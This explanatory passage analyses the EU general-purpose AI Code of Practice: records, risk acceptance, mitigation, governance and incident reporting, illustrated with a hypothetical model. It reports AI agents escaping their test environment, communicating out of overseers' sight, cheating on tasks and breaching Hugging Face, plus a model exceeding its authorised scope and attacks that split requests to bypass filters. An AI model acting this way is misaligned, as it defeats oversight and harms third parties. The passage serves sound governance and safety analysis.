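Some records stay with the Signatory until the AI Office asks for them. Measure 10.1 requires detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems (as far as the Signatory knows), the evaluations and their results, and the safety mitigations. The Signatory must keep these descriptions up to date and retain them for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market. For Lark-3, the earliest end date is September 2036.

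Much of this list follows the Act. Section 2 of Annex XI adds three items to the technical documentation of models with systemic risk: evaluation strategies and results; measures for adversarial testing and for adapting the model, such as fine-tuning; and the system architecture. These requirements also apply to providers that have not signed the Code.

A Signatory must also keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in its risk management, and of its reasons for choosing a particular state-of-the-art method. It can leave this information in emails, meeting notes and internal databases, and compile it only when the AI Office asks. The Code does not make clear whether the 10-year period also applies to these records. A careful Signatory would assume it does, since the decisions explain the contents of the technical documents.

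The public may see much less. Measure 10.2 requires Signatories to publish summaries of the Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A published summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. The Signatory first decides whether publication is necessary, and it has commercial reasons to decide that it is not.

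### Confidentiality and redaction

The AI Office receives the Framework unredacted. It also receives the Model Report unredacted, except where national security laws that bind the Signatory require redactions. A Signatory cannot withhold a passage from the AI Office because it is commercially secret, but the AI Office must protect the information under Article 78 of the Act. A Signatory can remove sensitive commercial information from public summaries, along with anything that would weaken its safeguards.

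The distinction makes sense for a source such as a cyber capability. The AI Office needs to know which requests get past Lark-3's filter, but publishing a list of them would help attackers. Without that list, however, outside researchers cannot check the claim that the filter works and must rely on the AI Office to do so.

A Signatory may deliver its Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must then submit an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the risk landscape. During that time, customers may already be using a model whose evaluation results the AI Office has not seen.

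### Relief for small firms and for less risky models

Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the somewhat larger firms that EU law calls small mid-caps, may shorten their Model Reports as far as their size and capacity make this necessary, but they must still write them. Firm size is an awkward basis for this allowance, because a company with few employees can train a very capable model. The Code's principle that detail should be proportionate to risk limits the allowance, so a small firm has less reason to shorten its report if its model is dangerous.

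Different relief applies to a "similarly safe or safer" model. For a given systemic risk, the Signatory compares the model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result. In the second case, the AI Office must also have its Model Report. The Signatory must know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

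The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The Signatory foresees no materially different scenario for the risk.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The Signatory knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

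If a model qualifies, the Signatory does not need independent external evaluators for that risk and need not publish a summary of its Model Report. It must still produce the Model Report and explain there how the model meets the conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, the Signatory has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

The arrangement saves work on models that add little risk. But a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even though it has never gone through the Code's assessment, so the comparison may repeat an old mistake. Benchmarks also measure mainly what a model can do, and the third condition covers only differences that the Signatory knows about, so a change in what the model tends to do might go unnoticed.

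Larkfield cannot use Lark-2 as a reference for cyber offence, because Lark-3 scores much higher. It might be able to use Lark-2 for harmful manipulation if the two models score equally there and nothing else relevant has changed.

### What providers have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of its Framework under the Code, and also its framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May 2026. It covers the four specified risks and describes three tiers for cyber offence:

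- In Tier 1, the model offers help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack.
- In Tier 2, it gives small organisations a substantial boost, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.
- In Tier 3, a model with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal.

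Tier 3 combines a capability with an affordance, because it describes a model with tools. The tiers for loss of control likewise combine skill, autonomy and the ability to deceive. OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that may change. It also treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

The published text contains no test scores that would place a model in a given tier, no safeguards for each tier and no forecast of when OpenAI expects to reach the next one. It also doesn't discuss how the analysis accounts for sources such as the number of users or the vulnerability of the affected environment. The text is a summary, so the full Framework may contain all of this. The absence of tiers for harmful manipulation is harder to explain, because the Code requires measurable tiers for every specified risk.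 OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may suit it better than testing before release. That may be scientifically right, but the Code makes no exception for it.

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, describes the company's alignment with the Code. The account is general, and its one worked example is cybersecurity. OpenAI notes that the same capabilities can help defenders find and repair flaws but also create new risks of misuse. It therefore controls access through a programme for legitimate defenders, and since May 2026 it has worked with EU and national cyber agencies to equip them with its most advanced cyber models. In the Code's terms, OpenAI leaves the capability in place and acts on the release strategy. The document includes no list of sources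 and no evaluation results, so a reader cannot judge how well this works.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is less closely tied to the Code. Anthropic (2026) describes it as the company's compliance framework for the California law and "other regulatory requirements", a phrase broad enough to include the Code. The December 2025 announcement did not mention harmful manipulation among the risks covered, but the July 2026 description does, and so matches the Code's four specified risks. The description mentions tiers for model capabilities but gives no thresholds. Anthropic also publishes system cards with evaluation results and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on threat models, safeguards and the overall level of risk. These are closer in substance to a Model Report than the framework is.

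METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the Code. The August 2025 version lists the capabilities, propensities and affordances that the developer considers when it selects risks. It also commits the developer to explaining in its model cards why it included or excluded each risk. The list omits some of the Code's entries, including lawlessness, the release strategy and the vulnerability of the affected environment.

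METR's cyber tier is more precise than OpenAI's. A model reaches METR's tier when, with good elicitation, it solves half of the offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer must have strong protection against parameter theft before developing such a model, and must verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced cyber capabilities. METR warns that these safeguards may not be sufficient, and it added in the November 2025 version that it does not consider the text state of the art.

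All these frameworks describe sources in general terms, as expected, because a company-wide document cannot show that a specific model has a capability or that a specific filter controls it. That evidence belongs in the Model Report and its supporting records, which the public may never see in full.

### A sample entry

The following example entry shows how Larkfield could bring together what it knows about one source. The Code prescribes no layout for such an entry. This one reflects what Larkfield knows in mid-August 2026, while its team is still preparing the Model Report.

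| Field | Entry for Lark-3 | Basis in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Offensive cyber capability: the model finds unknown flaws in industrial control software and writes code that exploits them | Measure 7.1 |
| Evidence | Testers used 40 control programs with unpublished flaws. Fully elicited and without safeguards, Lark-3 wrote working attack code for 22. Lark-2 managed 3, and human specialists with a week per program managed 18 | Measure 7.3 |
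| Effect of safeguards | With safeguards on, skilled testers obtained working code for 2 of the 40 | Measure 7.3 |
| Uncertainty | With only 40 programs, the true success rate could be about 40% to 70% without safeguards and 1% to 17% with them. Real control systems are larger than the test programs | Measures 7.2 and 7.3 |
| Linked scenarios | Criminals attack European electricity operators; the model leaves the test environment and attacks an operator | Measure 7.3 |
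| Safeguards and their limits | A filter blocks requests for attack code, but attackers can split a task into harmless-looking parts. Only vetted customers get the full cyber functions, but a front company might pass the check | Measure 7.3 |
| Owner | Head of Research; the Chief Risk Officer, who has no role in research or products, monitors the work | Measure 8.1 |
| Reopen the entry if | testers get past the filter in more than 4 of 40 tasks; customers gain a tool that runs code on live networks; or a similar model plays a part in an attack on control systems | Measure 7.2 |

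The figures suggest that Lark-3 matches human specialists and that Larkfield relies heavily on its safeguards. A single percentage would be misleading, because a 5% success rate with safeguards on sounds low, but the test cannot rule out a rate three times as high.

The filter and the customer checks do not protect against the second scenario, in which Larkfield itself runs the model without safeguards. The entry must therefore refer to a separate entry on weak containment, with its own owner and evidence. The full test logs, the exact model version and the filter settings remain in the records under Measure 10.1.

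### Paperwork and evidence

A company could meet these requirements with long, well-written reports that change none of its decisions. Its safety staff would spend time writing that they could have spent testing, and officials facing hundreds of pages might check whether every heading is present instead of whether the claims are true. The Code offers some protection against this. Detail should be proportionate to the risk, Signatories need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate, and they can refer to information the AI Office already has.

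Recital (j) gives the main reason for keeping records in advance. Samwald and colleagues write there that information about the events leading up to a serious incident is often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten or fragmented by the time a company learns of the incident. A provider that starts documenting only then may be unable to find out what happened.

This argument is strongest for logs, model versions, filter settings and dated decisions, which nobody can reconstruct later. If Larkfield deletes its filter logs after 30 days and hears of an attack after 60, it may never learn how the attackers got past the filter. The argument is much weaker for general descriptions of company policy, which staff could write just as well after an incident. The conditions for reopening an entry are useful because the provider writes them before an attack, when it isn't yet obvious which ones will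 matter.

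## What must a provider do once a risk is found unacceptable?

The sample entry for Lark-3 records how often testers got past the safeguards, but not whether that rate is low enough. Under the Code, Larkfield must decide this itself, using criteria it set out in its Framework. If a risk is too high, the company must reduce it and assess the model again before proceeding.

### How a company decides what is acceptable

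Under Measure 4.1 (Samwald and colleagues), a Signatory must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk it has identified, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. Without such a tier, the Signatory would have no fixed point at which further progress calls for stronger safeguards. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk other than the four specified ones, the Signatory may use different criteria.

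A risk that reaches a tier may still be acceptable once the safeguards for that tier are in place. A company can also define a tier that it will not accept at all. METR's template for such frameworks gives the example of a model that can carry out cyber attacks on its own with the sophistication and scale of a state's operations, at no more than the cost of human experts. A company could measure the cost fairly easily, but it would need further tests to measure sophistication.

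The Signatory must leave a safety margin when it applies its criteria. The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- **Sources:** the model may become more capable after the assessment.
- **Assessments:** testers may have failed to bring out everything the model can do, or similar assessments may have been wrong in the past.
- **Safeguards:** someone may bypass them or switch them off, or the model may undermine them.

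The Code does not specify how large the margin should be. It requires both each separate risk and the overall systemic risk to be acceptable, since several modest risks can add up to a serious one. But it provides no method for combining a cyber risk with a risk of manipulation.

### Why critics object to companies setting their own limits

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers themselves decide how much risk is acceptable, and that commercial interests could easily make them less cautious. It still considers the risk tiers an important protection, because companies define them in advance and so cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also counts this advance commitment among the Code's strengths. It adds that companies have typically compared test results with capability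 thresholds without estimating the actual risk, and that the Code now requires them to estimate it.

The protection is weaker than CSET suggests. A Signatory may update its Framework, including the tiers, as long as it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version. It can therefore still raise its limit shortly before a release, but the AI Office would see the change.

Martino Lena (2026) extends the criticism in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, arguing that companies also decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and need not disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them.

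The Code requires a Signatory to justify its criteria for accepting risk and explain to the AI Office how it decided to proceed. It is harder for officials to judge the limit a company sets, because neither the Act nor the Code contains a number to check it against. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore reach opposite decisions and both claim to have followed the Code.

### What Measure 4.2 requires

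A Signatory may proceed with developing, marketing or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. If they are not acceptable, or foreseeably soon will not be, it must act before proceeding. In particular, it must:

1. keep the model off the market, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary;
2. add safety measures, security measures or both;
3. identify the risks, analyse them and judge their acceptability again.

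The words "as necessary" let the provider choose the mildest step that is sufficient. It might change the licence or block one use instead of withdrawing the whole model. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall aims to get a system back from its users or to disable it. A provider that runs its model on its own servers can do both by switching off access.

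Because the rule covers development and use, a company may have to stop training a model or using it internally, even if it plans no release. Read literally, the rule would also prevent the company from running the model for the tests that the third step requires, but a sensible reading allows them under secure conditions.

The reassessment has to start from the beginning because a safeguard can fail or create a new source of risk. For example, a company that logs all customer requests to detect misuse also creates a store of attack methods that someone could steal.

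Measure 4.2 sets no deadline and does not require the provider to tell the AI Office that a model has failed its assessment. The Office normally learns the result of an assessment from the Model Report, so if the provider abandons the model before release, the Office may never learn of the failure unless it asks.

These steps also apply when an incident reveals the risk, but the provider then also has reporting duties. The Commission can request measures under Article 93 as well.

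### Safety measures and security measures

Safety measures act on the model's behaviour or on the way people use it. Measure 5.1 requires them to be appropriate to the release strategy and robust enough to withstand deliberate attacks. Such attacks include jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so as to get round the model's refusals, and further training that removes the refusals altogether. The Code's examples are:

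- filtering and cleaning the training data;
- monitoring and filtering what goes into the model and what comes out;
- training the model to refuse certain requests or to give unhelpful answers;
- giving access in stages, for example to vetted users first;
- offering tools with which others can reduce the risk;
- techniques that give quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour;
- identification, communication protocols and incident monitoring for AI agents;
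- newer techniques, such as ways to make a model's reasoning transparent.

A Signatory does not have to use all of these mitigations, and some are far less mature than others. Companies already widely use filters and refusal training, but nobody can yet give a strong guarantee about everything a large language model might do.

Security measures under Commitment 6 protect the model against theft and unauthorised access or release. A Signatory's Security Goal must include insiders and non-state outsiders among the attackers it names. The Signatory then implements the measures in Appendix 4 of the Code or equally effective alternatives. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) summarises the main areas, which include network access, unreleased parameters and insider threats. A Signatory may introduce the measures in stages as the model's capabilities grow.

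### Matching the measure to the source

The following table matches measures to sources of risk, which the Code does not do. It uses the Code's examples where they fit. The last column shows evidence a company could offer that the correction worked.

| Kind of source | Removing or reducing it | Containing its effects | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Filter the training data | Filter outputs; give the capability only to vetted users | After removal, experts cannot restore the capability; after containment, skilled attackers fail with the safeguards on |
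| Harmful propensity | Correct the data or train the model further | Monitor its reasoning and actions; require human approval for risky steps | Long and varied test runs, including some that the model is unlikely to recognise as tests |
| Access to tools | Withhold the tool | Limit what the tool can do and log its use | Neither testers nor the model can reach the tool or exceed its limits |
| Removable guardrails | Keep the parameters private | Make the safeguards harder to train away | Attackers with realistic budgets fail to remove them |
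| Exposure to theft | Delete unnecessary copies | Encrypt the rest and restrict who can reach them | An independent security review and simulated break-ins |
| Vulnerable surroundings | Help operators repair the flaws | Give defenders access before the general public | The share of affected operators that have installed the repair |

A test result supports a correction only if it measures the source of risk being corrected. A model that refuses 99% of requests for attack code still has the capability to write it, so the refusal rate is evidence only about the safeguard. A low estimate of theft risk is equally weak evidence that the model is secure if no one has tested its security by trying to break in.

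### Removing a source or containing it

Removing a capability generally offers better protection, since a model that cannot write attack code will not write it for a customer, a thief or an employee. However, filtering training data takes effect only when the company trains a model again, so Larkfield would have to repeat most of a very expensive training run to remove Lark-3's cyber skills this way. The product would also lose much of its value, because defenders rely on the same skills.

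The Code's recitals acknowledge this conflict. They encourage methods that address a danger precisely while preserving useful abilities, and accept that this takes more technical effort. It is also difficult to test whether a dangerous ability has been removed, because testers who fail to elicit it may simply not have tried hard enough.

Withholding a tool is quicker, and easier to check. It works well against risks that depend on the company's own software, such as a model attacking systems over a live network connection. It does much less if customers can connect the model to a similar tool of their own.

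Filters and vetted access leave the capability intact and have the gaps that Larkfield recorded in its entry for Lark-3. But a company can change them within days and preserve legitimate uses.

According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with strong cyber skills, only to vetted partners to reduce misuse and give cybersecurity systems time to adapt. The second aim makes the restriction a temporary measure, useful mainly if defenders repair their systems before similar models become widely available.

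### Models that anyone can download

Most forms of containment stop working once a provider publishes a model's parameters. Filters on the provider's servers do not apply to a copy on someone else's computer, and the provider can no longer vet users or block accounts. Users can attach their own tools to the model, and although the downloaded copy includes refusal training, they can often undo it with modest further training.

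Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data offers more lasting protection, because that knowledge is missing from every copy of the model. A skilled user may still put it back by training the model on the missing material, so the protection depends on how difficult that training is. Needing rare data and a specialist team could deter most criminals, but a cost of €500 will stop hardly anyone.

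The first step of Measure 4.2 has little effect on these models after release. The provider can stop offering the download and change the licence for later users, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded. Commitment 6 also requires the provider to keep the parameters secure only until it publishes or securely deletes them. The provider's main chance to correct the model is therefore before publication, when it should test a version from which experts have tried to strip the safeguards. The Code's example of staged access includes keeping the parameters private at first, which leaves time to find problems while the provider can still act on them.

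### OpenAI's decisions on the Astra models

Two decisions in September 2026 are examples of such corrections before release. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It kept the model's cyber capabilities but restricted access to them. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would receive the full capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

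The later GPT-6.1 Astra had a different problem. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Vetting customers would not have fixed this, because a model that exceeds its instructions can cause harm even when its user is honest.

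In the terms of Measure 4.2, OpenAI restricted one model and kept the other off the market. It based these decisions on its own policy and internal tests, so they are not evidence that EU law changed what it did.

### Who decides and who checks

Commitment 8 requires Signatories to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. It distinguishes four responsibilities:

- **Ownership:** executives who run research or product development manage the risks and the response to serious incidents.
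- **Support and monitoring:** at least one executive without such duties, for example a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and conducts risk assessments.
- **Assurance:** internal auditors and, where appropriate, external ones examine whether the whole process is adequate.
- **Oversight:** a committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body, oversees all of it.

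A company that allocates the work in this way, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. Other arrangements are possible, and smaller firms may make a single board member responsible for oversight.

The arrangement resembles the "three lines of defence" common in risk management. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that the research team report to the chief executive, the risk team to the board or its risk committee, and internal audit to the board or its audit committee. Separate reporting lines prevent a chief executive who wants an early launch from holding back bad news. The Code requires auditors to report to the supervisory level but does not require this of the chief risk officer.

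It also gives none of these people an explicit veto. Measure 4.2 forbids the company from proceeding when a risk is unacceptable, but the executives responsible for managing the risk may also want to launch the product. A careful company would let the chief risk officer stop a release until the board has decided.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study published on 28 October 2026, concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it describes as the most in need of clarification. It interprets the wording, context and purpose of the rules, and applies the principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a rule so that it has practical effect). It compares the requirements with good practice in other safety-critical industries and derives a detailed checklist. The checklist can help a company plan, but the study cannot change the Code.

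Companies have organised this work in different ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares Measure 8.1 with their published policies. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer with defined duties for designing and implementing its safety policy. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations after reviewing threat models and reports on capabilities and safeguards. A group can have more expertise, but a named officer is easier to hold responsible. The Code's approach calls for a named executive.

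People given responsibility for risk can achieve little without resources and support, so Measure 8.2 requires management to provide them with staff, money, information and computing power. Under Measure 8.3, the company must promote a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions and have no incentive to play down risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies similar criteria, including a risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function and a board committee for risk. A company could meet these criteria even if no one in these roles had ever delayed a product.

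### When a rival's model already poses the risk

Some companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. These provisions are called marginal-risk clauses because they concern the risk a model adds to what already exists. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found the idea, stated or implied, in the policies of at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

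The case for such clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if attackers can use another model, yet it still costs money, annoys legitimate users and may give a less careful competitor an advantage. OpenAI's April 2025 policy lets the company relax its safeguards only if it finds that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change and remains more protective than the competitor.

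Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make this judgement reliably. A company would have to establish that the other model is as capable as its own, that the other model's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Competitors keep many safeguards secret, and their published test results may be incomplete or not comparable. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied stricter protections because it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

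Even an accurate comparison might not justify weaker safeguards. Harm from bad health advice, for instance, grows with the number of users, so a second model that gives such advice adds to it. Attackers can also combine two models with slightly different strengths. Small concessions may accumulate too. If each of ten successive releases raised the risk by 5% over the last, the total increase would be about 63%.

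The Code accepts a limited comparison of this kind for security. Commitment 6 exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. The Code has no equivalent exemption for safety measures, and Williams and colleagues consider it unclear whether the comparison is allowed there. Measure 4.1 lets Signatories choose their criteria, which leaves some room for a marginal-risk clause. But it also requires them to show that the risks from their own model are acceptable, and a competitor's negligence does not reduce those risks.

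The AI Office addressed the issue on 17 July 2026 at a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, which brings together companies that have signed the Code. According to Maiziere (2026), in *Dispatch from Brussels*, a newsletter of the trade association techUK, the Office accepted that companies could rely on such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate evidentiary and procedural safeguards. He reads this as considerably narrowing the clauses.

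Accounts of the meeting differ on what the clauses permit. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a provider that advances its model's capabilities in response to a competitor, while CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes one that changes its approach to safety. A company could build a more capable model without weakening any safeguard, so the two descriptions are not equivalent. None of these accounts explains which circumstances are exceptional or what evidence is sufficient. A company that wants to use such a clause would be wise to present its evidence to the AI Office first.

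Anthropic's policy shows how competition can also affect a promise to stop. Its first version, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, the policy said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

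The reasoning, similar to that behind marginal-risk clauses, is that a pause by one company may achieve little if a less careful one takes the lead. But Measure 4.2 makes no exception for a company without a lead. As a Signatory, Anthropic remains committed to proceeding only when the systemic risks are acceptable, whatever its own policy allows.

### Lark-3 fails its first assessment

Larkfield's Framework places a model in cyber Tier 2 if, without safeguards, it can write working attack code for at least 25% of the test programs. Tier 3 begins at 80%. Lark-3 succeeded with 22 of 40, or 55%, which places it in Tier 2. Its true rate could be as high as 70%, which is still 10 percentage points below Tier 3.

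In Tier 2, the limit is that skilled testers get past the safeguards in no more than 10% of tasks. They did so in 2 of 40, or 5%. The Head of Research wants to proceed, but the top of the uncertainty range is 17%, and the Framework's safety margin requires that figure to be below the limit too. The Chief Risk Officer reports that the risk is unacceptable, and the board's risk committee postpones the release.

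Larkfield adds a monitor that examines all of a customer's requests together to detect attacks split into harmless-looking parts. The company then repeats the test with 120 new programs. Testers succeed with 3 of them, or 2.5%, and the top of the range falls to about 7%. The larger sample alone would not have been enough, because a 5% success rate on 120 programs would still have left the top of the range slightly above 10%.

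To address the scenario in which Lark-3 leaves the test environment, Larkfield closes the open link on the update server. An outside security team spends two weeks looking for another way out and finds none. The company also trains the model to stop when a permitted route fails. In 300 new test runs, the model never exceeds its instructions, but a model that exceeded them in 1% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test. Larkfield therefore relies mainly on the closed link.

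The reassessment identifies a new source of risk in the portable drives that staff now use to carry software updates into the test environment. An infected drive could bring in malicious code or carry the model's parameters out. Larkfield restricts the task to two employees, scans every drive on the way in and erases it on the way out. The risk committee then approves the release, and Lark-3 goes on the market on 28 September 2026, with its full cyber functions available only to vetted customers.

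## What must happen after a serious incident?

A model can pass its assessment, as Lark-3 eventually did, and still contribute to serious harm later. If it does, Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires its provider to track, document and report, without undue delay, both the incident and possible corrective measures. The report must therefore cover what the provider could do about the cause, as well as the damage.

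The Act does not define "undue delay" in days. For Signatories, Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines and specifies what a report must contain.

### A definition written for AI systems

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
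- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This wording suits the makers of high-risk AI systems, who have their own reporting duty under Article 73, but it suits model providers less well because they often have no control over the system that failed. If a medical company builds a triage tool on Lark-3 and the tool sends a dying patient home, Larkfield may learn of it only from the company, the hospital or a newspaper.

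The list also omits break-ins and stolen model parameters, unless they cause one of the four harms. The Commission closes this gap by reading the reporting duty together with the cybersecurity duty, and the Code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches. But the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions precedence over its own terms, so a company could argue that a break-in without any of the four harms is not a serious incident. That argument would be stronger for a company that has not signed the Code than for a Signatory, since the Code expressly sets a deadline for such breaches, which makes the Signatory's case weak.

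Official guidance helps only a little. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) concerns high-risk systems, although the definition of a serious incident is the same. The Commission then published a harmonised template for reports under Article 55 in November 2025, according to Bénin Web TV's *l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. A template helps a provider organise a report, but the provider must first decide whether the event is serious enough to report.

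### What goes into a report

Under Measure 9.1 (Samwald and colleagues), a Signatory must look for incidents in its own monitoring data and in outside sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It must also tell customers, users and other third parties how to report incidents to the Signatory or the authorities.

Measure 9.2 lists nine items that the Signatory must track, document and report, to the best of its knowledge:

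1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm and the people or groups affected;
3. the chain of events that led to the incident;
4. the model involved;
5. the available material showing how the model was involved;
6. what the Signatory has done or intends to do in response;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the factors that contributed to them and any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed;
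9. patterns in the monitoring data that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

The chain of events (the third item) and the root cause analysis (the eighth) overlap but serve different purposes. A chain of events might run from a customer's request through a piece of attack code to a power cut. The root cause analysis must explain why the model produced that code and why no safeguard stopped it, so it is the part of the report most likely to identify sources of risk. It should also cover organisational failures, such as an alarm that staff saw and dismissed, because the Code counts governance measures among the mitigations for systemic risk.

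A Signatory that does not yet have some of this information must say so in the report. The Code's recitals state that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may encourage companies to report early, but it does not guarantee that the Commission will ignore what it learns.

### Deadlines

The first report must contain items 1 to 7. Its deadline depends on the harm to which the model directly or indirectly led.

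| Harm | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-copying of model parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadlines evidently depend more on how quickly damage can spread than on how serious it is, since a Signatory has more time to report a death than a cybersecurity breach. The period always begins when the Signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. The Signatory must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm, and only exceptional circumstances excuse a late report. Starting the period at awareness is fair to a company that could not have known earlier,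 but it also gives a company with poor monitoring a later deadline.

Until the incident is resolved, the Signatory must send an updated report at least every four weeks. A final report with all nine items is due within 60 days of resolution. The Signatory may combine similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadlines for the first incident. It must keep the documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

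### Resolved incidents and near misses

An incident is "resolved" under the Code once the Signatory has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. For example, if a model helped criminals cut off a city's electricity, the incident would remain unresolved until the Signatory had addressed whatever made the attack possible, even if power had already been restored.

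A "near miss" is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Code does not require companies to report each one separately to the AI Office. Near misses matter mainly because they reveal sources of systemic risk before anyone gets hurt and usually happen more often than serious incidents. However, a company can learn from a near miss only if its staff recognise it as one.

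### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. It ran the tests in an environment that should have isolated the agents from the internet.

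OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour back to May. Agents that should have worked separately began leaving each other messages in an internal software service, and some reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

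The agents' activity brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that they had gained administrator-level control of the service. It took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had rebuilt their message board and were back on the internet. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

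Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. It linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, informed the company and went public the next day.

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed limited internal data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. METR, which examined the agents' behaviour, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack.

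Most of this information comes from OpenAI. The research firms METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their work therefore provides no independent check on how OpenAI handled the warning signs in May and June.

### Causes and corrections

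OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to score better, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting goals from one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more frequent during an earlier training run, which had rewarded some of the cheating.

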